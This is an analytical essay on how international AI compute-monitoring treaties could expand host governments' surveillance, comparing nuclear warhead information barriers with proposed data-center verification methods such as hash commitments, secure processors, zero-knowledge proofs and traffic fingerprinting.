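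Other examples suggest that the type of data matters more than the rules. American law kept census answers confidential until Congress suspended that protection during the Second World War. In 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, as the statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson showed in 2007. By contrast, the sensor network built to detect nuclear tests now also supplies data to tsunami warning centers. This is a new purpose for treaty equipment, but the readings concern movements of the earth and sea, and the change has probably saved lives.

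Two examples are too few to settle the question, and most census answers have stayed confidential, but the examples are a reason to judge each type of record in an AI treaty separately. A count of chips at a declared site is much like a plutonium balance. A list of who rented those chips is closer to a census, and a confidentiality rule that the host state can suspend would protect it only weakly.

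## What treaty monitoring would add to powers a government already has

A government that can suspend a confidentiality rule may not need a treaty to get the data. Its police can already enter a data center, order the operator to produce a customer's records and carry away the disks, and Chinese and Russian law do little to stop them. On this view, an authoritarian government would learn little new from equipment installed for foreign inspectors.

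O'Gara and colleagues make a more cautious version of this objection in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. They accept that a government monitoring AI chips might gain more control over the public. But authoritarian governments already use facial recognition and internet censorship, so "the marginal impact relative to existing digital surveillance activities is unclear". The impact could still be large, and their comparison leaves out the power to search a data center, which is a much closer substitute for treaty monitoring than facial recognition is.

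Ansari's classification of 20 monitoring and enforcement methods further supports the objection. The methods best suited to domestic regulation include cloud companies' billing records, identity checks on customers, and software that recognizes training jobs. Treaty verification relies mainly on other methods, such as meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and physical inspection. A government could therefore demand most of the records that expose customers even if it signed no treaty.

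### What the critics claim

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for compute governance, the use of control over chips to regulate AI. Most of the paper explains why this could work, but it also lists threats to personal privacy and the concentration of power among the risks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) quotes the earlier paper's warning that compute governance can also serve to "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes".

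Vipra's opinion article *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, about controls that the United States might build into exported chips, is more hostile. She worries that government control of technology "can lead to" function creep, the spread of a law or technology beyond its original purpose, as when police adopt facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. Effective chip controls, she writes, would make it "possible and perhaps even easy" to monitor and shut down computing that a government found inconvenient. Gomes cites her article but calls the outcome "likely rather than speculative", a stronger claim than hers.

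In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) considers an American rule that would make chips inspect their own computations for malicious use. He argues that this would be at least "a government-mandated security vulnerability" and at worst a backdoor for watching all AI computing on those chips. A treaty meter that only counted operations would reveal far less, but his objection applies to devices that examine what the computing is for, and some proposed network taps come close to that.

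The Clipper chip, which O'Gara and colleagues mention, is an example of mandated access. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s with a built-in way for agencies to listen to encrypted calls after showing their authority. Concerns about privacy and weaknesses in the technology prevented wide adoption. American police could already tap phones with a court order, so the opposition suggests that many people saw a difference between tapping particular lines and installing a chip that made every line ready for tapping.

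Ansari discusses several of these warnings, including that oppressive officials could misuse a chip registry, and concludes that "perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension". Nobody has tested these arguments by comparing what a government knew before and after it began monitoring AI chips, and neither Vipra nor Ball was writing about a treaty that both sides had agreed to.

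### Six possible gains

One way to test the objection is to ask, for each thing a treaty would provide, whether the host government could get it without the treaty and how hard that would be.

**Monitoring would create new records that police could seize.** Cloud companies already record chip-hours and power use, but few would otherwise have recordings of the traffic between chips or notes of interviews with their engineers. A treaty might also require operators to keep readings that they now delete after a few weeks. A capable government could order all this without a treaty, just as Russia ordered messaging services to store their users' messages, but a treaty would save it the expense of designing the system and the trouble of justifying it.

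**Standard formats.** Ansari cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, a language model, could in theory have hidden its training by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP each across different cloud companies. Catching this would require the companies to share records in a common format. A verifier therefore has a good reason to want a file of these shared records, which would also be the most useful file for finding a person.

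Without that file, an official who wants to know where a banned organization rents its chips must ask every operator. Suppose there are 200 operators, and each has a 1% chance of letting the organization know:

chance that at least one does = 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

The figures are illustrative and assume that operators act independently. But an official could search a pooled file in a minute without any operator knowing. The power to demand records works best against someone the police already suspect and can locate, while a searchable file also helps them find people they didn't know about.

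Treaty monitoring could give a government data that operators can't falsify. An operator who wants to protect a customer can leave a job out of the log or say that a disk failed. O'Gara and colleagues describe secure areas inside chips that would give regulators authentic measurements without relying on the operator's honesty. Each chip's public key would be in a registry, so an official could check a signed report against a record of who owned the chip. Ansari notes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on computing figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Signed readings would be new even to governments with strong legal powers. They could also protect customers from false accusations, because police would need the chip's secret key to invent evidence of a forbidden job. They wouldn't protect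 someone whom the government wants to punish for work they really did.

**Privately held chips.** Cloud companies' records don't cover chips that a laboratory or newsroom keeps on its own premises. The police may enter those premises too, but they first have to know the chips are there. They could find out from a registry that tracked chips through resale, but most governments would struggle to build one without help from foreign manufacturers and distributors.

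Many data centers belong to foreign cloud companies that may keep their customer files in another country, where the host's police can't easily collect them. A treaty registry could give the customers' names to the host's national authority, which might then pass them to another government, as Bangladesh passed refugees' details to Myanmar. Suppose an exiled newspaper rents chips in a neighboring country. The government it fled can't send police into that data center, so it would benefit if a friendly host had a list of tenants to share. The objection that governments already have the powers they need overlooks this case, because those powers end at the border.

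A treaty would give a government's surveillance international legitimacy. Apple and Telegram have resisted government demands for access to encrypted data. A company would find it harder to refuse a demand made under a treaty meant to prevent a catastrophe, and foreign governments that had signed the treaty would have weaker grounds to object. Legislators might also approve collection they would otherwise resist. A treaty could revive, as an international obligation, something like the US proposal of January 2024 to identify foreign cloud customers.

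### Three kinds of host

How much these gains matter depends on what the host can already do. The table compares a state that already watches its population closely, a state with weak technical capacity, and a democracy whose safeguards are eroding. The ratings are judgments based on the arguments above.

| Gain | Extensive surveillance | Weak technical capacity | Eroding safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
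| New records | Small: the state can order them now | Large: it lacks the staff and equipment to create them | Large: courts or legislators might have blocked them |
| Standard formats | Small to moderate: it already joins many files | Large: it may have no system for joining them | Large: separate files are a practical protection |
| Data operators can't falsify | Moderate: companies and local officials can mislead the center | Moderate: it has few auditors | Moderate: operators lose a way to resist |
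| Privately held chips | Moderate: some owners are unknown | Small at first: few people own such chips | Large: many laboratories and firms own them |
| Foreign tenants | Moderate: foreign companies may hold the files abroad | Large if foreign companies run most data centers | Moderate: existing law often covers foreigners |
| International legitimacy | Small at home | Moderate: it may bring money and training | Large: it weakens domestic opposition |

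The objection that monitoring would add little is most convincing for a state that already has extensive surveillance. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues) describes China's Sharp Eyes program, which connects more than 200 million cameras. In Xinjiang, a police platform combines data from cameras, Wi-Fi and checkpoints to flag people it rates as risky. The authorities there would learn little more about a local critic from the power use of a row of servers. The central government might learn more about its own local officials, some of whom have tampered with air-quality monitors to make their cities look cleaner. Signed meter readings would make similar tampering harder at a data center.

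A state with weak technical capacity may have sweeping legal powers but nobody who can interpret a network log. Gomes cites a count in which only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. He proposes development-bank funding for pilot projects and investment in national institutions that can audit the signed reports from chips, so that poorer countries don't merely live under other countries' rules. A treaty would need similar support, since a host that can't check its own operators can't make reliable declarations. But analysts who learn to recognize patterns in a data center's traffic can apply the same skills to a phone company's. The UN's help with passenger records raised a similar concern that technical capacity would grow faster than legal protection.

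Such a state would gain a lot relative to its existing powers, but the gain would perhaps be modest in absolute terms while the state has few AI chips and few people renting them. It would grow if foreign companies built large data centers there. Gomes also proposes that regional bodies, under organizations such as the African Union or ASEAN, verify the chips' reports. His main aim is to reduce dependence on rich countries, but these bodies could also keep some of the detail from national police.

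In a democracy, the state usually has the technical skill for domestic surveillance, but the law, the courts and public opposition restrain it. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 report that found 42 countries moving toward autocracy, many of them current or former democracies. They also argue that governments can get around safeguards that still exist on paper. One of their examples is SyRI, a Dutch system that scored people for the risk of welfare fraud, which they group with secret programs that legislators learned about only after leaks. A Dutch court stopped SyRI in 2020, so the safeguards did eventually work, but only after the system had been used for years.

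If a treaty's records already exist when such safeguards fail, a new government can use the records immediately. Without the treaty, it would need time and perhaps a new law to start collecting them. Weakening American safeguards would expose far more tenants than the same change almost anywhere else, because the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in 2025, according to figures that Gomes cites.

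Treaty monitoring may therefore add the most power where a government now lacks the means or the permission to watch computing closely. A treaty could give states with weak capacity equipment and training, and give democracies a legal reason to monitor. China and Russia already have much of both. Real countries don't fit these types neatly. India, for example, holds competitive elections, but Barez and colleagues report that its Central Monitoring System lets the government intercept communications without going through the phone company. Treaty monitoring would probably add more to the Indian government's knowledge of who owns chips than to its ability to read messages.

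### How a treaty could reduce a host's power

A treaty could also leave a host with less freedom to watch people than it has now. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update to their monitoring functions unless several international parties had approved it, which might stop one government from quietly expanding what the chips record. An agreement could also permit controls only where national security required them. Ideally, they add, a chip would disclose information only with the knowledge and consent of its owner or operator, so a security service could not secretly get a copy from the chip.

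Gomes proposes that the rules expire unless governments renew them, and that civil society groups have access to the audit logs and the right to challenge decisions. Those groups would need to be independent of the government. A government that decides which organizations may exist could give these roles to its own supporters.

Better monitoring might also replace more intrusive checks. O'Gara and colleagues think reliable information about where chips are and what they do could reduce the need for broad export controls, though they warn that governments might want extremely high confidence before relaxing any. Under American export rules, data centers abroad that want advanced chips already have a strong reason to investigate who owns their customers. If a treaty replaced those checks with a count of chips and a limit on very large training runs, companies would collect fewer names, and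 the host government could demand fewer from them.

Most of these limits would apply only to the treaty's own equipment and records. A host could obey them and still require operators by law to install a second meter and keep a second log. To prevent that, the treaty would have to restrict what a government may collect for itself in a monitored data center, and China, Russia and the United States would probably all refuse to let foreigners decide this. They might accept a narrower rule that barred prosecutors from using treaty records except to prove a treaty violation. This rule would be easiest to enforce in a democracy with working courts, where a defendant could ask a judge to exclude the evidence. In a state without independent courts, a prosecutor could ignore the rule or use the treaty records to find the same facts elsewhere.

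## Information barriers, from nuclear warheads to data centers

One way to stop prosecutors from misusing treaty records is to make the records unreadable. Arms-control engineers have worked for decades on information barriers for nuclear warheads. These devices measure something secret and show only an agreed result, such as a red or green light. Several AI proposals would use the same idea in data centers.

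If two states agree to dismantle some of their warheads, the host may bring out a closed container and declare that it holds one. If the inspectors take its word, the host could dismantle dummies and keep the real weapons, but if they open the container or measure its radiation freely, they may learn how the weapon works. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) says a solution must accept genuine warheads, reject fakes and reveal no secrets. According to the paper, worry about leaks has kept such checks out of practical use for more than fifty years.

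Treaties between the United States and Russia therefore focused on missiles and bombers. The last of them, New START, expired in February 2026. No state has yet tried to prove to a treaty partner that it has dismantled a warhead, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore et al., 2026).

### From the detector to the light

The most developed official design came from the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002. Its purpose was to let the agency's inspectors check plutonium from dismantled weapons. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe how the device would work:

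1. The container goes into a shielded chamber, where detectors count neutrons and record the energies of gamma rays.
2. Simple computers work out from these readings which types of plutonium are present and how much there is. They have no hard drives, and they keep secret readings only in memory that empties when the power goes off.
3. Another unit compares the results with agreed thresholds.
4. A one-way link passes a yes or no to a display outside.
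5. A separate "security watchdog" cuts the power if anyone intrudes, which erases the readings.

The parties agreed on three questions: whether plutonium was present, whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as in weapons material, and whether its mass was above a threshold, which they had yet to set in 2001.

The device also had an open mode for unclassified samples, in which inspectors could see all the data. They could measure a known sample in open mode, then again in secure mode, and check that the lights matched the data they had seen. Apart from power, the measuring equipment had no connection to the switches that selected the mode, so it should have worked the same way in both.

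American laboratories built two prototypes. At a demonstration in 2000, Russian experts watched one of them measure a real weapon component in secure mode, then chose an unclassified sample for a repeat measurement. The Initiative ended after elections in both countries, when the new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away", in the words of Thomas Shea, a former IAEA official. Scientists demonstrated another prototype in 2009, but no inspector has used the system under a treaty.

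### Attributes, templates and two kinds of trust

The Trilateral device checks attributes, which are properties that any warhead of the relevant kind should have. Attributes are easy to explain, but a lump of plutonium with the right mass and composition would pass without being a warhead. Tighter thresholds would exclude more fakes but might reveal the warhead's design, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out.

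A template check instead compares each object with a reference warhead. If the reference is a fake, every matching fake will pass, so inspectors might pick the reference at random from deployed missiles, on the assumption that a state wouldn't arm its missiles with dummies.

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built a template device called the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, explain that it sorts gamma rays into 17 energy bands and compares the counts with the template's, roughly as follows:

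mismatch = average over the 17 bands of (measured − template)² ÷ expected variance

A mismatch below 4 confirms the object. One processor handles the secret spectrum and another runs the display, with a steel plate between them. Once secret measurements begin, only code numbers for fixed messages pass between the processors, sent as light through pinholes.

Both governments have to trust such a device. In certification, the host checks that the device is safe and neither keeps nor sends out secrets. In authentication, the inspectors check that it is the device they agreed to and that its results are true. Each process makes the other harder. Inspectors would like to see raw data, run diagnostics and take the device home, but each of these could leak a secret. The host would like to build the device, examine it in private and remove every unnecessary output, but this would make the device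 easier to rig. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls certification "a prime opportunity for tampering by the host".

For TRIS, Seager and colleagues gave priority to protecting the secrets and concluded that the host had to supply the equipment. They then gave the inspectors several ways to check it. A scanner checks the welded steel case for holes and identifies the case by the random pattern of crystals in its welds. To test the software, an inspector enters a number, and the device calculates a short code from that number and its stored programs. The code must match one from an identical device whose software the inspector already trusts. Both sides also supply random numbers for the secret key that signs the template, so neither can work out the key alone.

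In the first version, one chip held data that this software test didn't cover, and the unit that sorted the gamma rays sat outside the protected case. Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010), in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*, reported fixing both problems in a prototype. After more than twenty years, the engineers were still working on how to check the device itself. The latest version, which Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) describe in *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, has separate cases for the two processors and circuit boards set at an angle that makes them easier to X-ray.

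Britain and Norway worked together to design an information barrier. Norway has no nuclear weapons and may not lawfully learn how to make them, so its experts had to trust a result without seeing the data behind it. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a portable, battery-powered device that shows whether plutonium contains more than a set share of plutonium-239. The partners tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved the calculation, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. They wrote the software twice, in a high-level language and in one close to machine code, to find out which was easier to check. They found joint design useful for building confidence but called the device a research tool. They had not settled how to interpret its result for an object whose composition the inspectors didn't know.

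### Canceling out the secret

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston objected that information barriers make inspection equipment more complex and harder for either side to trust. They proposed a measurement that would never record the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) applied this idea to neutrons and supported it with calculations.

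The inspectors shine a neutron beam through the object onto detectors that form a bubble when a neutron interacts with them. Thicker or denser parts let fewer neutrons through, so the bubble counts would normally form a picture of the object's inside. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with as many bubbles as a genuine warhead would prevent from forming there. In this invented example, a detector with nothing in front of it would count 1,000 bubbles.

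| Detector | Preload | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Right | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 650 | 1,200 |

With a genuine warhead, the inspectors see a count of about 1,000 everywhere, which they could have predicted without measuring anything. Random variation is about √1,000, or 32, so the fake's extra 200 on the right is easy to notice.

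The host could cheat by preparing a preload of 350 for the fake's right-hand detector. To catch this, the inspectors ask for two sets of preloaded detectors and choose at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the test object. A host that made one honest set and one false set has a 50% chance of a mismatch in each round. With new sets each time, its chance of getting through five rounds is (½)⁵, or about 3%.

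In the first experiment, reported in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues used metal cubes in place of warheads. Seven detectors, each with a target of about 1,200 bubbles, showed nothing unusual when the pattern of cubes matched the reference, and clearly exposed three of four altered patterns. In the fourth, an aluminum cube had replaced a steel one, and chance alone would produce a mismatch that large 1.3% of the time. Philippe and colleagues recommended a stricter test or repeated measurements for such cases. They used only one viewing angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material.

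Inspectors still have to take much on trust, because they are not allowed to examine the preloads or watch the host make them. GlobalSpec, an engineering website, reports that Sandia researchers have worked on another imaging method to avoid this problem.

Kowitt and colleagues returned to the information barrier but built it without a computer. They argue that nobody can fully inspect a modern chip because it has millions of parts too small for X-ray imaging. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to test separately, and only 15 of them handle the raw signal. It counts neutrons in two agreed time windows and shows the totals on a row of lights. A uranium sheet of undisclosed thickness, placed in the beam, disguises the totals. Engel and Danagoulian (2019) demonstrated this method in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced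 nuclear resonances*.

In a test, the ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. The samples were simple plates, and the test didn't settle how to certify the detector, cables or neutron source.

### A barrier for a data center

In a data center, the barrier could be a sealed box that processes the operator's records and shows only "within the limit" or "not within the limit". Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Each night the box receives the job log and signed readings from the chips and power meters. It checks that the readings match the declared jobs, adds up the FLOP for each training run and compares the totals with the limit. Then it updates the result if necessary and erases everything except the running totals of unfinished runs. If the national authority and the verifier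 both see only the result, neither gets a list of customers.

Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a similar scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance*. Narrow-purpose hardware in ordinary data centers would record what ran there, and a special data center that both sides had verified would run the compliance tests without exposing the data. They judge that states couldn't verify rules on data center computing this way today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues' network taps and power sensors also depend on confidential analysis, some of it in small clusters that both sides guard. They list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an unsolved problem. This difficulty led Kowitt and colleagues to give up chips altogether.

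The closest thing to a working version uses confidential computing, a security feature of some processors that hides data while a program uses it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration by OpenMined, a nonprofit, with the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. Participants inspected one another's code and ran it on private data from several organizations without revealing the data. Harack argues that this is safer than using a human inspector, who may remember anything they see, because both sides can check every byte of the code. Checking the chip that runs the code is much harder.

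Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough to protect commercial models, but wouldn't count on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. A customer with reason to fear one of those governments would be relying on it to stop that same government, in a data center on the government's own territory.

### Where the comparison fails

The host of a warhead inspection is protecting its own secrets. Letting the host build the information barrier and examine it in private makes sense, because the host already has everything the device could reveal. In a data center, many of the secrets belong to customers, who need protection from the host state, among others. If the host state certified the device as it would in a warhead inspection, it could add a hidden output for itself while making sure there were no others. Inspectors who tested only the indicator light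 wouldn't notice.

Even a perfect information barrier hides only the data that passes through it, so police could still demand logs from the data center operator. Most host governments therefore wouldn't need to tamper with the monitoring device.

The zero-knowledge method has another safeguard that doesn't carry over to data centers. If the host uses the wrong preload, the detectors may show part of the warhead's design, so a host that cheats risks revealing its own secrets. In a data center, a failed check might instead expose a customer's job, which an unscrupulous host would have little reason to avoid.

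Two practical suggestions from Langner and colleagues also become riskier when the monitored facility serves customers. Engineers had spent much time looking for faults that appeared only in secure mode, when they couldn't see any diagnostics, so Langner and colleagues considered giving the host a private display of error codes. They also described signal splitters, which would let a country use the same expensive detectors for its domestic accounting and for IAEA checks. Both ideas are reasonable when the host owns the plutonium. On a network tap, however, a private display could become a channel to the security service, and a splitter would give the service a copy of customers' traffic.

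Training runs also change more than warheads do. Inspectors can measure a warhead again next year, but a training run ends and the next one may use different chips and methods, so there is no reference run for a template check. Attribute checks are more suitable, since total FLOP is a reasonable attribute. But an operator can falsify a training log, while plutonium emits radiation regardless of what its owner declares, so the information barrier also needs readings from equipment the operator doesn't control.

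New chips and training methods would require new software, and both sides would have to examine each version before trusting the box again. A circuit like Kowitt and colleagues' has no software to update, but engineers have to adjust or replace parts to change what it measures. Such a circuit might be acceptable in a box that adds up energy or chip-hours, but it wouldn't work in one that had to tell training from other jobs, because that takes a program that has learned from examples.

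Finally, a yes-or-no answer reveals little only if officials can't choose the question. If they could set the limit themselves and ask about one customer, each answer could halve the range of possible totals, and after 20 questions they would know the customer's use to within about a millionth of the starting range. They could also ask about the whole site, then about the site without that customer. If the light changed from red to green, they would know that the customer's use had pushed the site over the limit. The treaty would have to fix the questions, the groups of chips and the timetable in advance, and the box would have to reject any request that didn't match them.

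### What still protects users

Several features of warhead devices would still help, though they protect users better from the verifier than from the host. The table's assessments are inferences from the warhead designs.

| Feature | Against the verifier | Against the host |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no output | Strong if the questions are fixed | Keeps customers' details out of the national authority's files, but not out of the operator's |
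| Memory that empties without power | Inspectors have nothing to take away | Police who seize the box find little in it |
| Tamper-evident case | Shows the host whether inspectors opened it | Shows inspectors whether the host opened it, but only afterwards |
| Private examination by the host | Strong | None, and it gives the host a chance to tamper |
| Joint design | Strong if both states have capable engineers | Weak if both states accept a box that the host can read |

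A barrier would be most useful for data that wouldn't exist without the monitoring, such as recordings of the traffic between chips. If a tap analyzed that traffic within the device and immediately erased it, police would have no recording to collect later, unless the government had ordered its own tap.

Customers would also need someone to certify the box on their behalf. Independent engineers could look for hidden outputs, using a method that Kowitt and colleagues adopt from earlier warhead research. One side supplies several identical devices, and the other takes apart all but two, chosen at random. If the supplier had doctored two of them, the chance that both would survive is:

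chance = 2 ÷ [n × (n − 1)], where n is the number of devices supplied

With ten devices, this is about 2%. However, spying on one customer may take only one doctored device, and if one of the ten were doctored, it would be one of the final two 20% of the time. Lowering that to 2% would mean building 100 devices and destroying 98. This might be affordable for a simple energy counter made of common parts. But if each device needed eight H100 chips to analyze network traffic, the engineers would destroy nearly $25 million worth of chips to install two devices.

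## Collecting less data and keeping it for less time

Police can't seize a record that nobody made or that the operator has already erased. Data minimization means collecting, sharing and keeping only the data needed to check compliance. It can stop a treaty from adding much to the records that operators keep for billing, but it can't remove those records.

### How little a question needs

Suppose an operator reads one counter on each of a server's eight chips 60 times a minute:

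60 readings × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 8 chips = 691,200 readings a day

That is about 250 million readings a year. If the verifier only needs to know whether the site stayed within its training limit each month, 12 yes-or-no answers a year are enough. This calculation doesn't describe a real system, and some device must still process the readings to produce each answer. But nobody has to send the readings abroad or keep them afterwards.

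How much data a verifier needs depends on the treaty's rule. Baker and colleagues point out that to check a cap on how many chips a country may own, the verifier must count the chips and search for hidden ones, but doesn't need to know how they are used. For a rule about training, the verifier must know how much computing went into training, but not what the rest was used for. It then doesn't need to see users' conversations with a chatbot, as long as it can confirm that the chips running the chatbot weren't training a model.

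One way to confirm this is to lock chips into small groups with slow links between them. Such grouping would protect users well, but it may not stop training for long. Ansari rates the chip-level version as speculative and notes that start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

The amount of data needed also depends on the period being checked. A site with fewer than about 385 H100s couldn't reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month even at full speed, so a chip count would be enough to rule out a run of that size within a month, without any readings. If a run may last a year, a chip count can rule it out only at sites with fewer than about 32 H100s.

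### Totals and rounding

The simplest way to share less data is to report totals instead of individual readings, which operators can already do with their billing records. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which cloud companies would report each customer's total FLOP to BIS or accredited auditors twice a year. These reports would not show when each job ran, but they would still list every customer.

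A treaty could ask for totals by site instead, and for names only above a threshold. Rounding each site's total to the nearest 10²³ FLOP would hide more, since a newspaper's small training job of 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP would make no visible difference. But it would also let a cheat hide up to 5 × 10²² FLOP at each site, or a run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread across twenty sites.

In experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, a verifier using only a power meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a chip's capacity. Adding every restriction they considered, including re-running the declared work, lowered that figure to 5.9%. If that held for a site with 10,000 H100s, the hidden capacity would equal 590 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days at full speed. Re-running work also requires the original code and data, so improving detection this way reduces privacy.

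### Committing now and checking later

Commitments reduce that drawback by letting the operator withhold the data unless the verifier asks to check it. A program turns a file into a short code called a hash. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to a long, unpredictable file. The operator gives the verifier the hash now, as a commitment, and can't later substitute a different file.

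Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied this to limits on training:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware copies the part of the model in its memory and stores a hash of the copy.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. It gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read the hashes stored on them.
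4. The operator takes the original transcript to a neutral computing cluster, which both sides trust and which has no outside connection. The cluster checks the transcript against the hashes, re-runs short segments of the training and tests whether the run followed the rules. Only the results leave.

The number of chips to inspect each month is:

chips = log(1 − chance of detection) ÷ log(1 − share of capacity used × chance that a chip holds a copy's hash)

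If each chip makes a copy every ten days on average, about 95% will have made at least one within a month. At a site with 10,000 H100s, 10²⁴ FLOP is about 3.9% of a month's capacity, so inspecting 62 chips gives a 90% chance of detection. Strictly, the 90% figure applies to a run that reaches twice the limit, because copies made before a run passes the limit don't show a violation. Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among ten million chips worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

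The transcript is the method's weak point, because re-running the same training gives slightly different numbers and researchers have fooled earlier checks with forged transcripts. Shavit left a provably secure check as an open problem, and in 2026 Ansari still rated the method as needing research. The method also covers more people than the limit on large runs suggests. An inspector can't tell from one chip's hash whether the run was large or small, so the operator must have a transcript for every run on a sampled chip. Since the operator doesn't know which chips inspectors will choose, it has to keep transcripts of all runs, a university group's as well as a frontier developer's.

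A smaller scheme, described in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), already works in tests. It divides training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. The cloud company stores the numbers at the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer. Later the customer picks some blocks, and a secure processor recomputes them and reports whether the results match. In tests with several open models on real secure processors, the scheme added little to training time. The customer checks the cloud company in this scheme, but under a treaty the verifier would do the checking, and the customer would be one of the people whose data the company had to store.

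### Secure processors

The secure processor in that scheme relies on confidential computing, as OpenMined's demonstration did. Under a treaty, the processor could produce an attestation that a run stayed below the limit without including the underlying log.

Companies already sell such processors, including Nvidia's H100, but Ansari rates their use for treaty verification as needing more research. According to his survey, the versions for AI chips did not yet cover jobs spread over many chips, which include all large training runs. Researchers have also repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older secure-processor technology, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Jin and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis, but a host state might attempt them.

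### The cost of a mathematical proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator show that it followed the declared steps without anyone having to trust a chip. The operator commits to the model and data, runs the job and produces a short proof, which the verifier can check within seconds. In principle, the operator could then delete everything it had kept for the treaty, since the verifier would have nothing left to challenge.

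Producing the proof is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 13 minutes. For a light form of fine-tuning, proving one step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, a three-day training run would take about eight years to prove on the same chips.

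AI chips are fast partly because they do approximate arithmetic on short numbers. Many proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers about 256 bits long and must account for every intermediate result. Proving one fine-tuning step of a seven-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the system had to process it one layer at a time.

Proving less takes less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof that a finished model performs as claimed on examples chosen by an auditor, so the computation needed doesn't grow with the length of the training. Xia and colleagues list its time for a 13-billion-parameter model as 131 seconds, but this figure comes from adding up tests of separate operations on synthetic data. The proof also wouldn't establish total FLOP. For text generation, one company claims to prove 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model, but Xia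 and colleagues note that the claim comes from a company blog post without peer review.

Even an efficient proof would cover only the runs that an operator declares. The verifier would still need to count chips and account for their computing time to detect undeclared runs.

### Fingerprinting a data center's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes detecting undeclared work with a device on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. An operator could still run a secret job inside the cluster, but would have difficulty getting the results out unnoticed.

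The device would normally sit where the data center has already removed the internet encryption, so it would handle readable text. It has three main tasks:

1. It overwrites parts of each packet's header that could carry a hidden message, such as port numbers. The replacement values come from random numbers that the operator and the verifier generate together, so neither can choose them.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message either.
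3. It computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier.

The contents include users' questions and the model's answers. If the data center also encrypts its internal traffic, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the operator must keep the keys.

The device does not need a processor that both sides trust. Each side supplies some of the parts and monitors the other's through optical splitters, passive pieces of glass that send a copy of the light down a second fiber. The operator can therefore confirm that only hashes go to the verifier. This avoids the need to inspect a modern chip, a problem that has troubled the designers of information barriers.

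The verifier can later challenge any hash. The operator then sends the questions and answers it was computed from to a secure facility, which re-runs the model and checks whether the result produces the same hash. The verifier doesn't see the text. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of finding at least one of them, however much traffic there is.

Hashing a very short text does little to keep it private. There are only about 200,000 possible tokens, so someone could hash them all and match each hash to its token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a powerful machine could guess sequences of up to about seven likely tokens within a month. They recommend hashing at least ten tokens together, or 100 packets at a time.

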